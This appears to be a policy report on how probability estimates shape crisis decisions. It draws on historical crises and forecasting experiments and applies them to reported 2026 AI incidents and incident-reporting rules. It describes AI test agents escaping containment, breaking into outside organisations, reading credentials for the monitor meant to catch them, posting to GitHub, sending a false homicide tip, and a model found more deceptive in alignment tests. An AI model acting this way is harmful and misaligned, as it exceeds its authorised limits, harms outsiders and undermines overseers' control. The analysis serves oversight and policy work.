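According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. It then ran an openly available model on its own machines. Hugging Face also reported the break-in to law enforcement and, according to The Decoder, had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

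A rough probability estimate might have helped OpenAI most on 17 July, when its staff were asking whether a stranger had taken OpenAI's data from Hugging Face. They could also have estimated the chance that the attacker was one of OpenAI's own models. Hugging Face had described the attacker as a swarm of agents that seemed to run on security research software, and OpenAI had been running hacking tests with agents that had repeatedly broken their limits. Even a 2 per cent chance would have justified spending a day searching the logs.

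The clues were weaker then than they look now. Hugging Face thought the attacker might be using a hijacked commercial model or an openly available one, and many people outside OpenAI use security-research tools. The employees who read the announcement may not have known about the June alert. But a search takes so little effort that it would still have been worthwhile, and an early result would have been valuable. On 19 July agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool meant to detect them.

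The monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC that day, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. The agents read the secrets during those five and a half hours, and an agent solved its assigned challenge at 17:34.

By 20 July, OpenAI hardly needed a probability estimate to decide whether to warn Hugging Face. Its responders had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI judged the two events "likely" related, which is far more certainty than a warning to a victim requires, and told Hugging Face the same day.

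OpenAI (2026) gave no probability of further break-ins, or of anything else, in its announcement of 21 July. The technical report's account of the response contains none either. Somebody at OpenAI may still have given one that week.

### What OpenAI paused, and on what grounds

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and cut most of the test environment's external connections. The next day it said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity" while it fixed the weaknesses. It was briefing the board-level Safety and Security Committee on the controls and their effects.

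Shutting down the models took longer. The intrusion was carried out mainly by an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and those derived from it, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version that had been running with little traffic. It would have been useful to ask on 23 July how likely the shutdown was to be complete, because an answer of 80 per cent would have given managers a reason to keep looking.

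OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some for Astra, its next major model, to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It announced on 18 August that it was pausing some model work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company had found Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always promised to act "if we felt" that capabilities were outpacing safety and alignment. This is a threshold of a sort, but nobody outside the company could tell when OpenAI had reached it.

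A few days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down because its own safety measures were good enough. Like General Taylor and Robert McNamara in 1962, the two companies gave opposite answers without saying how large they thought the danger was. They may have disagreed about the risk, or they may have faced different risks because their models and safeguards differed. Commercial pressure could also have influenced either company, since both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

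OpenAI had shown in a separate incident that it could stop a model early. On 20 July it said it had paused an unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic began reviewing the records of its cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, after finding cases where Claude "may have accessed the internet". It identified three break-ins the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July, although it had trouble reaching one.

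Anthropic halted its tests because break-ins might have occurred, before it had confirmed any. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had let a run continue despite seeing evidence of misbehaviour. Timing probably explains the difference more than the companies themselves do, since by 23 July the industry had seen how badly such a test could go.

Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 records and found three break-ins, or one per 47,000, so someone supervising a single test could reasonably have thought the risk negligible. At the same rate, a company planning another 141,000 tests should expect about three more break-ins, and the chance of at least one is about 95 per cent if the tests are independent. Deciding whether to stop one test therefore requires a different estimate from deciding whether to keep running the programme. The past rate is only a starting point for either estimate, because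 newer models are more capable and Anthropic has since changed its controls.

The AI agent that Anthropic used to search for the relevant records also missed a group of them. Staff found these in August while preparing files for METR, an outside research group that evaluates AI models. The missed records documented a fourth break-in, from January.

Outsiders have asked for the figures needed for a better estimate. In a letter of 2 September, Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that Anthropic had not said how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. That count would show how often the first step towards a disaster occurs, as records of volcanic unrest show how often magma begins to rise, but it would not give the probability of a disaster.

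### The false police tip

The July halt covered hacking tests, but Claude had also acted badly in an unrelated test. On the night of 18 July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model submitted a tip claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

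Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not told it not to submit forms. It is therefore debatable whether the model breached a limit, and a rule that triggers action only when an agent breaks an explicit instruction could have missed the incident.

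According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found in its logs on 28 September that its model had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police 72 days earlier. The company told the public on 9 October, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". The police system had marked the tip as spam, and *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that it does not seem to have diverted any police resources. This was lucky, because a detective who read the tip might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist.

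Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". OpenAI's staff apparently had no such condition for restarting on 7 July. Anthropic's condition would be stronger if it specified a minimum detection rate. Monitoring that catches 90 per cent of such actions and monitoring that catches 99.9 per cent could both pass as reliable, but the first misses a hundred times as many.

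| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the developer told the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Claude at three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Claude at a fourth organisation | January | August | September |
| Claude's false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October |

In all four cases the harm was over before the developer knew about it. Developers could not rely on the victims to alert them either. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but PBS reports that two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not noticed theirs, even though Claude had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. At Pinatubo, by contrast, scientists had ten weeks of earthquakes and gas readings to revise their estimate. An AI company that first estimates the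 risk after finding an incident can still decide whom to warn and what to shut down, but to prevent the harm it has to estimate the risk before it starts the test.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

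OpenAI gave a test result as its reason, which is the closest any of these decisions came to an agreed threshold. It had already introduced an alignment evaluation that could block Astra and similar models even from internal use. A test result is not a probability of harm, since a model that deceives its testers may not deceive its users, and the deception may not matter. But a company that has decided beforehand which result will stop a release can act without working out that probability. The Pinatubo alert levels worked in much the same way, tying warnings to instrument readings.

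Managers might adjust the standard when a valuable release is about to fail it. OpenAI gave up a planned launch in this case, which is some evidence that its tests constrained its release decisions.

### The cryptography warning of December

On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Eight technology companies backed the government's call the same day in *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026).

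On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately discovered the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret, so outsiders cannot work out how long they took to report the weaknesses.

Officials' statements were both reassuring and alarming. EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) quotes a separate joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", and British officials also said there was no immediate threat. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote "Yes, it's a big deal" after receiving a briefing.

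These statements are compatible because they concern different periods. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Suppose a message sent at the end of a three-year migration must stay secret for another ten years. The relevant risk is that somebody can break the encryption within 13 years. If the chance were 3 per cent a year (an invented figure), it would be about 0.25 per cent over the next month and about 33 per cent over the 13 years. An official could truthfully see no immediate threat in the first figure and still want everyone to hurry because of the second. Like the eggs in 1976 and the Covid tests in 2020, the migration has a long lead time, so officials have to decide to begin it long before the danger arrives.

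The companies' joint statement contains no probability. One argument for leaving it out is that an adversary might learn from a figure such as "40 per cent within two years" how close a working attack was. But "no immediate threat" is little help to a hospital or bank deciding how much to spend on the migration. The companies' own migration schedule is the best clue to how likely they think the danger is. They had expected to finish moving their systems several years from now, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. They may partly want to set an example, but a company is unlikely to compress years of work into months over a danger it considers remote.

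### Standing estimates of catastrophe

Leaders of AI companies publicly give probabilities for the overall outcome of AI rather than for single incidents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, put the chance of "annihilation" at 20 per cent on Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025. Both spoke before the incidents of 2026.

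These are standing estimates, which people hold from month to month regardless of recent events. They have no deadline, and the event is often vague. Things could go really badly without annihilation, so Amodei's figure and Musk's may be further apart than they look. OpenAI's on-call staff could not have used either figure to decide whether to stop a test on 27 June.

OpenAI and Anthropic cited alerts, test results and unreliable monitoring as their reasons for the pauses described above. Neither cited a standing estimate. A high estimate might still make a company more cautious in general, and Amodei's may have done so at Anthropic. But it cannot settle a particular choice, because the threshold rule also depends on how much an action would achieve. If a two-week pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 25 per cent to 24.9, it would reduce the expected harm by a thousandth of the harm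 a catastrophe would do, which is still an enormous amount. If rivals would simply carry on, leaving the chance at 25 per cent, the pause would have no benefit. People who give the same estimate can therefore disagree about whether a pause would help.

Leaders could make these estimates more useful by saying how an incident changed them. Someone who said 25 per cent before the Hugging Face break-in and still says 25 per cent should be able to explain why the break-in did not change their estimate. They may have expected something like it, or they may think a break-in during a hacking test is weak evidence of how models behave elsewhere. Either answer would show what evidence would change their estimate.

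OpenAI and Anthropic have also reportedly held exercises for the day after an AI disaster. In exercises near Naples and Auckland, volcanologists were reluctant to call for an early evacuation, and it was better to discover this in a rehearsal than in a real crisis. An AI company could find out whether its own staff are similarly reluctant by asking each of them, before every decision in the exercise, how likely they think further harm is and what probability would change their advice.

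## What the cases have in common and what experiments add

In the seven crises outside AI, only one probability estimate clearly changed what people did. Astronomers warned governments when the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth passed 1 per cent. The other estimates came too late, never reached the decision-maker, supported a choice already made, or had effects that are hard to separate from those of other evidence.

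| Case | Number or phrase | Who gave it | When | Actions agreed in advance? | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cuba, 1962 | One in three to even odds of war | Kennedy | After the crisis | No | Retrospective |
| Cuba, 1962 | 90% of known missiles destroyed | Military chiefs | After a tentative choice of blockade | No | Justified the choice |
| Swine flu, 1976 | "Unknown"; privately 2–20% | Health officials; committee members | Before the choice | No | Private figures set aside, because nobody passed them on |
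| Covid, 2020 | "A reasonable chance" of 100,000–300,000 deaths in a pandemic | Whitty | Seven weeks before lockdown | No | Apparently set aside |
| Pinatubo, 1991 | 1% or 3% chance of a disaster within a year | Scientists | 24 days before the evacuation of Clark | Yes, tied to alert levels | Unclear; the alert levels did more |
| Bin Laden, 2011 | 30–95%; Obama's own 50% | Advisers; Obama | Before the choice | No | Advisers' figures set aside; effect of Obama's unknown |
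| Ukraine, 2022 | 50% if Russia suffered a major defeat | Intelligence agencies | Before most of the warnings | Only for after a strike | Probably hastened warnings; nuclear posture unchanged |
| Asteroid, 2025 | 1.3% | Three calculation centres | Before the warning | Yes, at 1% and 10% | Changed the choice to warn |
| AI incidents, 2026 | None published | – | – | A test that could block some OpenAI models | No estimate to assess |

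### Did agreed actions make numbers matter more?

The asteroid case suggests that a probability estimate affects decisions more when people have already agreed what to do once it reaches a certain level. Pinatubo partly supports this, since officials there had tied evacuation plans to alert levels and mostly followed them. In the other crises, decision-makers could do what they already preferred almost regardless of the estimate.

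This comparison has a problem, because it is much easier to tell that an estimate changed a choice if someone set a threshold for it in advance. Obama's 50 per cent may have mattered as much as the astronomers' 1.3 per cent, but he never said what figure would have been too low. Agencies also tend to agree on thresholds for dangers they can measure well, and those estimates deserve more trust with or without a threshold.

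People did not always take the actions they had agreed on in advance. Kennedy dropped the plan to attack any site that shot down a U-2, and the space agencies postponed the mission planning that their own rules called for. Both decisions look reasonable. The asteroid rule that people did follow only required them to send a message. These cases therefore support automatic triggers more strongly for cheap steps than for expensive or dangerous ones.

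### Precautions and main policies

Probability estimates seem to have influenced precautions more than main policies. The estimate for Ukraine probably sped up the warnings to Moscow but left the US nuclear posture unchanged. The Pinatubo percentages may have encouraged planning for an evacuation that came more than three weeks later.

The threshold rule explains this, since a small or rough estimate is enough to justify a cheap precaution. The exact figure therefore rarely affects whether to take one. Suppose advisers disagree about whether the chance of losing £1 billion is 1 per cent or 10 per cent, and each possible precaution would prevent the whole loss. A precaution costing £1 million is worth taking at either figure, and one costing £500 million is not worth taking at either. The disagreement matters only if the precaution costs between £10 million and £100 million, so better estimates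 would be most valuable in that range.

The swine flu programme does not fit the pattern, because US officials adopted its main policy without a numerical probability. They saw vaccinating the whole country as a precaution, so they hardly asked how likely a pandemic had to be to justify it.

### Divided and conditional estimates

The three asteroid centres' disagreement did no harm because the same steps applied to all their peak estimates. Obama's advisers also gave different estimates, but he had no threshold to compare them with. In 1962 and 1976, the advisers did not exchange figures, so their disagreements stayed partly hidden. Advisers who state their estimates as numbers can see that they disagree, and a threshold lets decision-makers tell whether the disagreement needs to be resolved before they act.

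People easily lost or confused the conditions attached to probability estimates. A news report dropped the condition from Whitty's warning about Covid deaths, and journalists still disagree about which Russian defeat the 50 per cent estimate referred to. The Pinatubo scientists drew each condition as a branch of a diagram, which made it hard to quote the last percentage without noticing the earlier ones. This is only one case, but drawing a diagram takes very little effort.

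### How much can seven famous cases show?

These patterns are suggestive at best. A probability clearly changed a choice in only one of the seven crises outside AI, and that crisis was one of the two that had agreed actions tied to a scale. If agreed actions made no difference, this overlap would still occur by chance 29 per cent of the time.

The cases are also unrepresentative, because people remember crises that ended in disaster, a narrow escape or a dramatic success. Historians don't write about a road crew that gritted the roads because of a 20 per cent forecast of ice, although the probability clearly changed the crew's choice. Famous crises therefore probably understate how often numbers are useful. The record may also omit failures, such as secret estimates that led governments to take needless precautions.

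Comparing the cases is more useful for suggesting why a probability estimate might matter than for measuring how often it does. Experiments can test part of this directly by giving many people the same imaginary crisis and changing only how the odds are presented.

### An experiment with 407 national security officials

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether officials respond differently to probabilities expressed in numbers and in words. The researchers recruited 407 people from two American military education programmes. Sixty-two per cent were US officers at or just below the rank of colonel, 13 per cent were officers from other countries, and 25 per cent were civilians from the intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies. The researchers also surveyed 3,017 members of the public through Amazon Mechanical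 Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

In the first experiment, participants read proposals for a hostage rescue in Syria, a drone strike in Yemen, and support for an Afghan leader who offered to fight the Taliban. Some, chosen at random, read the odds in words, and the others read them in numbers. In one version of the rescue, for example, it was "likely" (65 per cent) that the hostages were at the suspected site and, if they were, "very likely" (80 per cent) that soldiers could bring them out alive. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they supported the mission and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

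The researchers tested the common fear that numbers make weak evidence look solid, which would make people given numbers keener to act and less interested in waiting. The results were mostly the opposite. The figures for waiting in the second and third rows come from a draft of the study, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2015), *Behavioral Consequences of Quantifying Probability Assessments*.

| Group | Effect of numbers on support for acting | Effect of numbers on support for waiting |
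| --- | --- | --- |
| 199 officials, one version of the rescue | −0.81 points | +0.97 points |
| 208 officials, all three proposals | −0.10 points (not significant) | +0.32 points |
| About 1,460 members of the public, all three proposals | −0.45 points | +0.38 points |

Among the 199 officials, average support for the rescue fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. These are large changes on a seven-point scale.

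However, the evidence that numbers make officials more cautious about acting comes almost entirely from the hostage rescue proposal. The 208 officials saw three proposals, each in an optimistic, neutral or pessimistic version. Numbers significantly reduced their support in only one of the nine combinations, the neutral version of the rescue, which was also the only one the 199 officials saw. Numbers reduced the public's support for all three proposals, so the effect is probably not limited to hostage rescues, but this is much less certain for officials.

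It is also unclear why support fell. People who see 65 and 80 per cent can multiply them to find that the rescue has only a 52 per cent chance of success, which is harder to do with "likely" and "very likely".

Another possibility is that the words made the mission sound better than the numbers did. The researchers treated "unlikely" as equivalent to 35 per cent when describing the risk to civilians, but an earlier review they cite found that people interpret "unlikely" as 16 per cent, "likely" as 69 and "very likely" as 85. By those figures, participants given words would have thought that the rescue had a 59 per cent chance of success and less than half the stated risk to civilians. They saw the terms arranged in order on a scale, which may have reduced the mismatch. If the mismatch explains part of the result, participants given numbers were more cautious at least partly because they had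 a more accurate idea of what the analysts meant.

Misunderstandings of this kind have been serious in practice. Friedman, Baker and colleagues describe how the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the 1961 plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs about a 30 per cent chance of success, but told Kennedy in a written report that it had "a fair chance". The report's author expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable.

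### Numbers and overconfidence

When the officials made estimates themselves, they were less accurate using numbers than using phrases. In the second experiment, the 208 officials answered 35 questions about world affairs, such as the chance that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14 per cent worse than those who chose from seven phrases.

The main reason was overconfidence. According to the draft, 26 per cent of the numerical answers were 86 per cent or higher, while only 13 per cent of the verbal answers were "almost certain", the equivalent category. The difference came largely from the worst estimators. Among the better half, people using numbers did about as well as people using words, which suggests an organisation could reduce the problem by training its advisers or choosing them carefully.

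Friedman (2025) has since measured overconfidence on a much larger scale in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. He collected 63,130 estimates from 1,894 military and civilian officials of more than forty NATO allies and partners. When they said there was a 90 per cent chance that a statement was true, it was true only 57 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 per cent to everything.

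Expressing probabilities in words does not reliably prevent overconfidence, whatever advantage it had in the earlier experiment. Statements that officials called "almost certain" were true 68 per cent of the time.

The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were asked about. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that one terrorist group had killed more civilians than another, and asked others for the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to about 100 per cent, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110. Asking only for the chance of a disaster may therefore produce an answer that is somewhat too high. An easy way to check is to ask someone else for the chance that it won't happen.

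A warning that took about two minutes to read improved participants' scores. It told 689 randomly chosen participants that earlier groups had been overconfident, and they scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who did not read it (lower is better). This is a useful gain for so little time, although 0.274 is still worse than the score for answering 50 per cent every time.

### Are real intelligence forecasts any better?

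Forecasts in finished intelligence reports have done much better than these surveys. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts a Canadian intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. Of these, 94 per cent were on the right side of 50 per cent, and the average Brier score was 0.074. The analysts were underconfident, meaning that events they thought were likely to happen did so more often than they had predicted. They were most cautious about the hardest questions and those that mattered most to policymakers.

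*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), a follow-up by the same researchers, examined 3,622 forecasts and again found that the 2,013 that could be scored were accurate but underconfident.

The Canadian results are probably better than Friedman's partly because the Canadian questions were easier. One of the Canadian forecasts was that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months, which is usually a safe prediction. Mandel and Barnes also left out forecasts whose outcome was unclear, about a fifth of those with numerical probabilities. Counting them as partly right or wrong would have raised the Brier score only to 0.090.

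Friedman suggests that another reason may be that organisations correct, or even overcorrect, their members' overconfidence. His surveys measured quick, individual judgments, while the Canadian forecasts came from written reports. If he is right, a leader should treat the two kinds of estimate differently. An adviser who says "90 per cent" across a table during a crisis is making a judgment much more like those in Friedman's surveys, and is probably too confident. The same figure in an agency's written assessment may be about right, or even too low.

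Neither body of evidence includes many forecasts of rare catastrophes. A unit that forecasts elections and ceasefires accurately may still be poor at distinguishing a 1 per cent chance of nuclear use from a 5 per cent chance, and finding out could take decades of forecasts.

### What time pressure does to probability judgments

People under time pressure tend to give probabilities that are less accurate and closer to 50 per cent. Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, taught 41 people how sets of three events affected one another, then gave them 6, 9 or 20 seconds to estimate the probability of one event given what they knew about the others. The researchers excluded 15 people whose errors were so large that they might not have understood the task, leaving 26.

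A shift in estimates towards 50 per cent would matter most for unlikely disasters. If pressure moved an adviser's estimate a fifth of the way to 50 (an invented figure), an estimate of 2 per cent would rise to about 12 per cent, enough to cross the evacuation threshold for Vesuvius. An estimate of 90 per cent would fall to 82, which would rarely change the decision.

People may not notice that haste has made them less accurate. In *Math Anxiety and Metacognition*, time pressure reduced average test scores from 73.8 to 67.9 per cent among roughly 200 participants, but did not significantly reduce their confidence. In *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, a study of 97 nurses and nursing students, time pressure did affect confidence, raising it on easy cases and lowering it on hard ones. The experienced nurses were overconfident by about 7 percentage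 points on average, while the students were slightly underconfident, so experience does not guarantee well-judged confidence.

Feeling threatened could improve judgment by reducing people's usual tendency to revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad. In *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018) told some of their 36 laboratory participants that they would have to give a speech in front of judges. The researchers then asked everyone to estimate their own risk of misfortunes such as burglary, showed them the average risk, and asked for a new estimate. The bias towards good news disappeared in the threatened group. It also weakened among firefighters on duty as their anxiety rose.

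However, *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, a study of reactions to information about the chemical triclosan, found that stress could make people less responsive to alarming information. So it is too early to say that stressed advisers take warnings more seriously.

The effect of stress on willingness to take risks is even less clear. *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making* (Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues, 2016) found no effect among 120 people. *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion* (Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues, 2014) found an effect among 75, though stress did not change how strongly people preferred known odds to unknown ones. Researchers cannot yet say whether a stressed leader would act at a lower probability than a calm one.

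None of these experiments closely resembles a real crisis, in which a deadline may be six hours rather than six seconds, and people may be responsible for lives rather than worried about a speech. The most relevant finding is probably that haste can reduce accuracy without much reducing confidence, which is a good reason for advisers to make estimates before an emergency where they can.

### Do numbers create false precision?

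Many intelligence professionals worry that a number makes a guess look like a measurement. Friedman and colleagues quote the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, who warns that numbers convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". Their first experiment provides the best available answer to this worry, because officials who were given numbers were no more willing to act and were somewhat more interested in gathering further information. According to the draft, numbers also had no consistent effect on how confident people felt about their decisions.

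In both the verbal and numerical versions of the experiment, participants read that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. The experiment therefore supports giving leaders numbers along with a clear warning about the evidence, but it does not show that "65 percent" without that warning would be as safe in a briefing.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that the Canadian forecasts, though good, became substantially less accurate if readers relied on their own interpretations of the verbal probability terms. They therefore recommend using numbers.

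### Does the first number anchor everyone else?

The first number stated in a meeting may pull later estimates towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Friedman cites evidence that first impressions anchor later judgments and that groups do not necessarily remove their members' biases. Members of a group can even push one another towards more extreme views.

None of the experiments described here tests whether a number anchors a crisis meeting more than a phrase such as "almost certain" would, so this objection remains largely unanswered. But it applies more to the way a meeting collects estimates than to numbers themselves. The scientists who gave estimates for the swine flu paper in 1976 did so individually and anonymously, so they could not anchor on each other's figures.

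### Will advisers be blamed for their numbers?

In the second experiment, officials gave more extreme answers in numbers than in words. One might fear the opposite, that advisers who have to give numbers will stay close to 50 per cent to protect themselves, because an adviser who says "10 per cent" may look foolish if the disaster happens, while one who says "a real possibility" can claim to have been right either way. But the officials' careers did not depend on their survey answers, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do if their careers were at stake.

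The Canadian evidence is more useful here because the analysts were doing their real jobs. They were more cautious about important questions, as one would expect if they feared criticism, yet few of their forecasts were between 40 and 60 per cent. Fear of blame may have made the forecasts somewhat less accurate, but it did not make them useless.

The fear is still reasonable. An adviser who correctly gives a 10 per cent chance to each of 20 independent dangers has an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them happen. People who judge the adviser by that event alone will think the estimate was wrong, even though about two of the 20 should be expected to happen. Organisations can protect good advisers only by keeping all their estimates and scoring them together, but Friedman notes that American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted this because they feared it would expose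 analysts to excessive criticism.

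## What now triggers action in an AI incident

In December 2026, an American AI company whose agent escapes from a test can follow detailed but voluntary federal guidance. It must report some incidents to California and will soon have to report them to New York. Politicians and one AI company have also drafted proposals that would let governments shut down or block a model. None of these rules and proposals sets a probability of harm at which anyone must act. Most take effect after a defined event, such as an agent evading its monitors, and the few that cover future harm use words like "imminent" and "credible".

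### The federal guidance of October 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) responds to the summer's break-ins with ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. Three US agencies wrote it together: NIST, the government's technical standards body; the National Security Agency (NSA); and CISA, which defends civilian networks. It uses the government's preferred term for advanced AI, "super intelligence" (SI), so an "SI control incident" is an AI control incident.

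Under the agencies' definition, an agent can breach an implicit limit. The false police tip therefore counts as a breach, because Anthropic plainly did not want its model to invent a witness, even though it had not told the model to leave forms alone. An incident does not have to affect an outsider. However, if an attacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies count its actions as instructed.

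A near-miss is an event that carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming an incident but did not become one. "Reasonably foreseeable" could mean almost any probability, since people can foresee a 1 per cent risk. A broad reading does little harm if the response takes little effort.

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff let the run continue despite the agents' message board. The run was at least a near-miss by the agencies' definitions. A company that followed the guidance would have had a written policy of "intended responses to defined scenarios", software to enforce it automatically, and a fast way to terminate the agents. But each company chooses its own scenarios and responses, so its policy could still let such a run continue.

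The agencies also want companies to adopt clear indicators, criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses. They leave severity scores to future work, so companies may rate the same incident differently. A useful score would have to account for what might happen next. The message board had done no known damage on 27 June, so a scale based only on damage would have put it at the bottom. Suppose it had a 5 per cent chance of leading to a break-in 100 times as harmful as a brief outage. Its expected harm would then be five times the outage's (0.05 × 100), so it should rank higher than an outage that has already ended.

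Even the agencies' own descriptions of a control incident differ. The NSA's announcement of the guidance (2026) described control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", but the formal definition does not require such impacts. An engineer who had read only the announcement might not have counted the message board as a control incident.

CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that the guidance also calls for executives to be more personally involved in pausing and restarting projects, once staff have told them the risks. Their involvement would have been useful on 7 July, when OpenAI restarted its tests before the leaders of its incident response knew about the message board. Automatic enforcement makes more sense for the initial pause, because agents can do a lot of damage while an engineer tries to reach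 an executive at night.

Any such trigger depends on monitoring. METR's president told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch the models they test, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies advise against relying on AI monitors alone.

The guidance says that after an incident, a company should verify and strengthen its containment before resuming, coordinate with those affected, notify the government and inform the public. It sets no penalty for a company that does none of this. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which covers a meeting of more than 400 people in May, leaves the question of how to divide responsibility between developers, deployers and users to future work.

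### How quickly companies must report

Reporting duties are the most developed part of the law.

| Rule | Status | What the developer has discovered | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | In force | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
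| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty | Other serious harm | 15 days |

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophe. It also covers loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if death or injury results. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also qualifies, if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. According to an analysis for the California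 State Assembly, a risk is catastrophic if it would kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the deception clause applied. OpenAI's agents communicated through a channel their operators had not intended, but a lawyer could argue either way about whether that was deception and whether it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The clause does not specify how large an increase is material, so it is unclear whether a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent would count, since it doubles the risk but adds only one chance in a thousand.

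The 24-hour rule comes closest to a trigger based on likelihood. According to the law's text on Counsel Stack, a developer who discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The developer judges whether the risk is imminent. The state's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and can pass them on to other authorities, but the reporting section gives it no power to stop a model.

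New York's deadline is much shorter than California's usual 15 days. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write rules under it. The office can also approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative reporting standard, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Based on IRMI's list, a New York report has the same contents as a California one: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally, with no estimate required in either state of how likely further harm is.

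In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The deadlines come from a code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce the duties on these models from August 2026. The code also asks developers to estimate the probability and severity of the largest risks as part of their regular assessments, but they can give these estimates in words rather than numbers.

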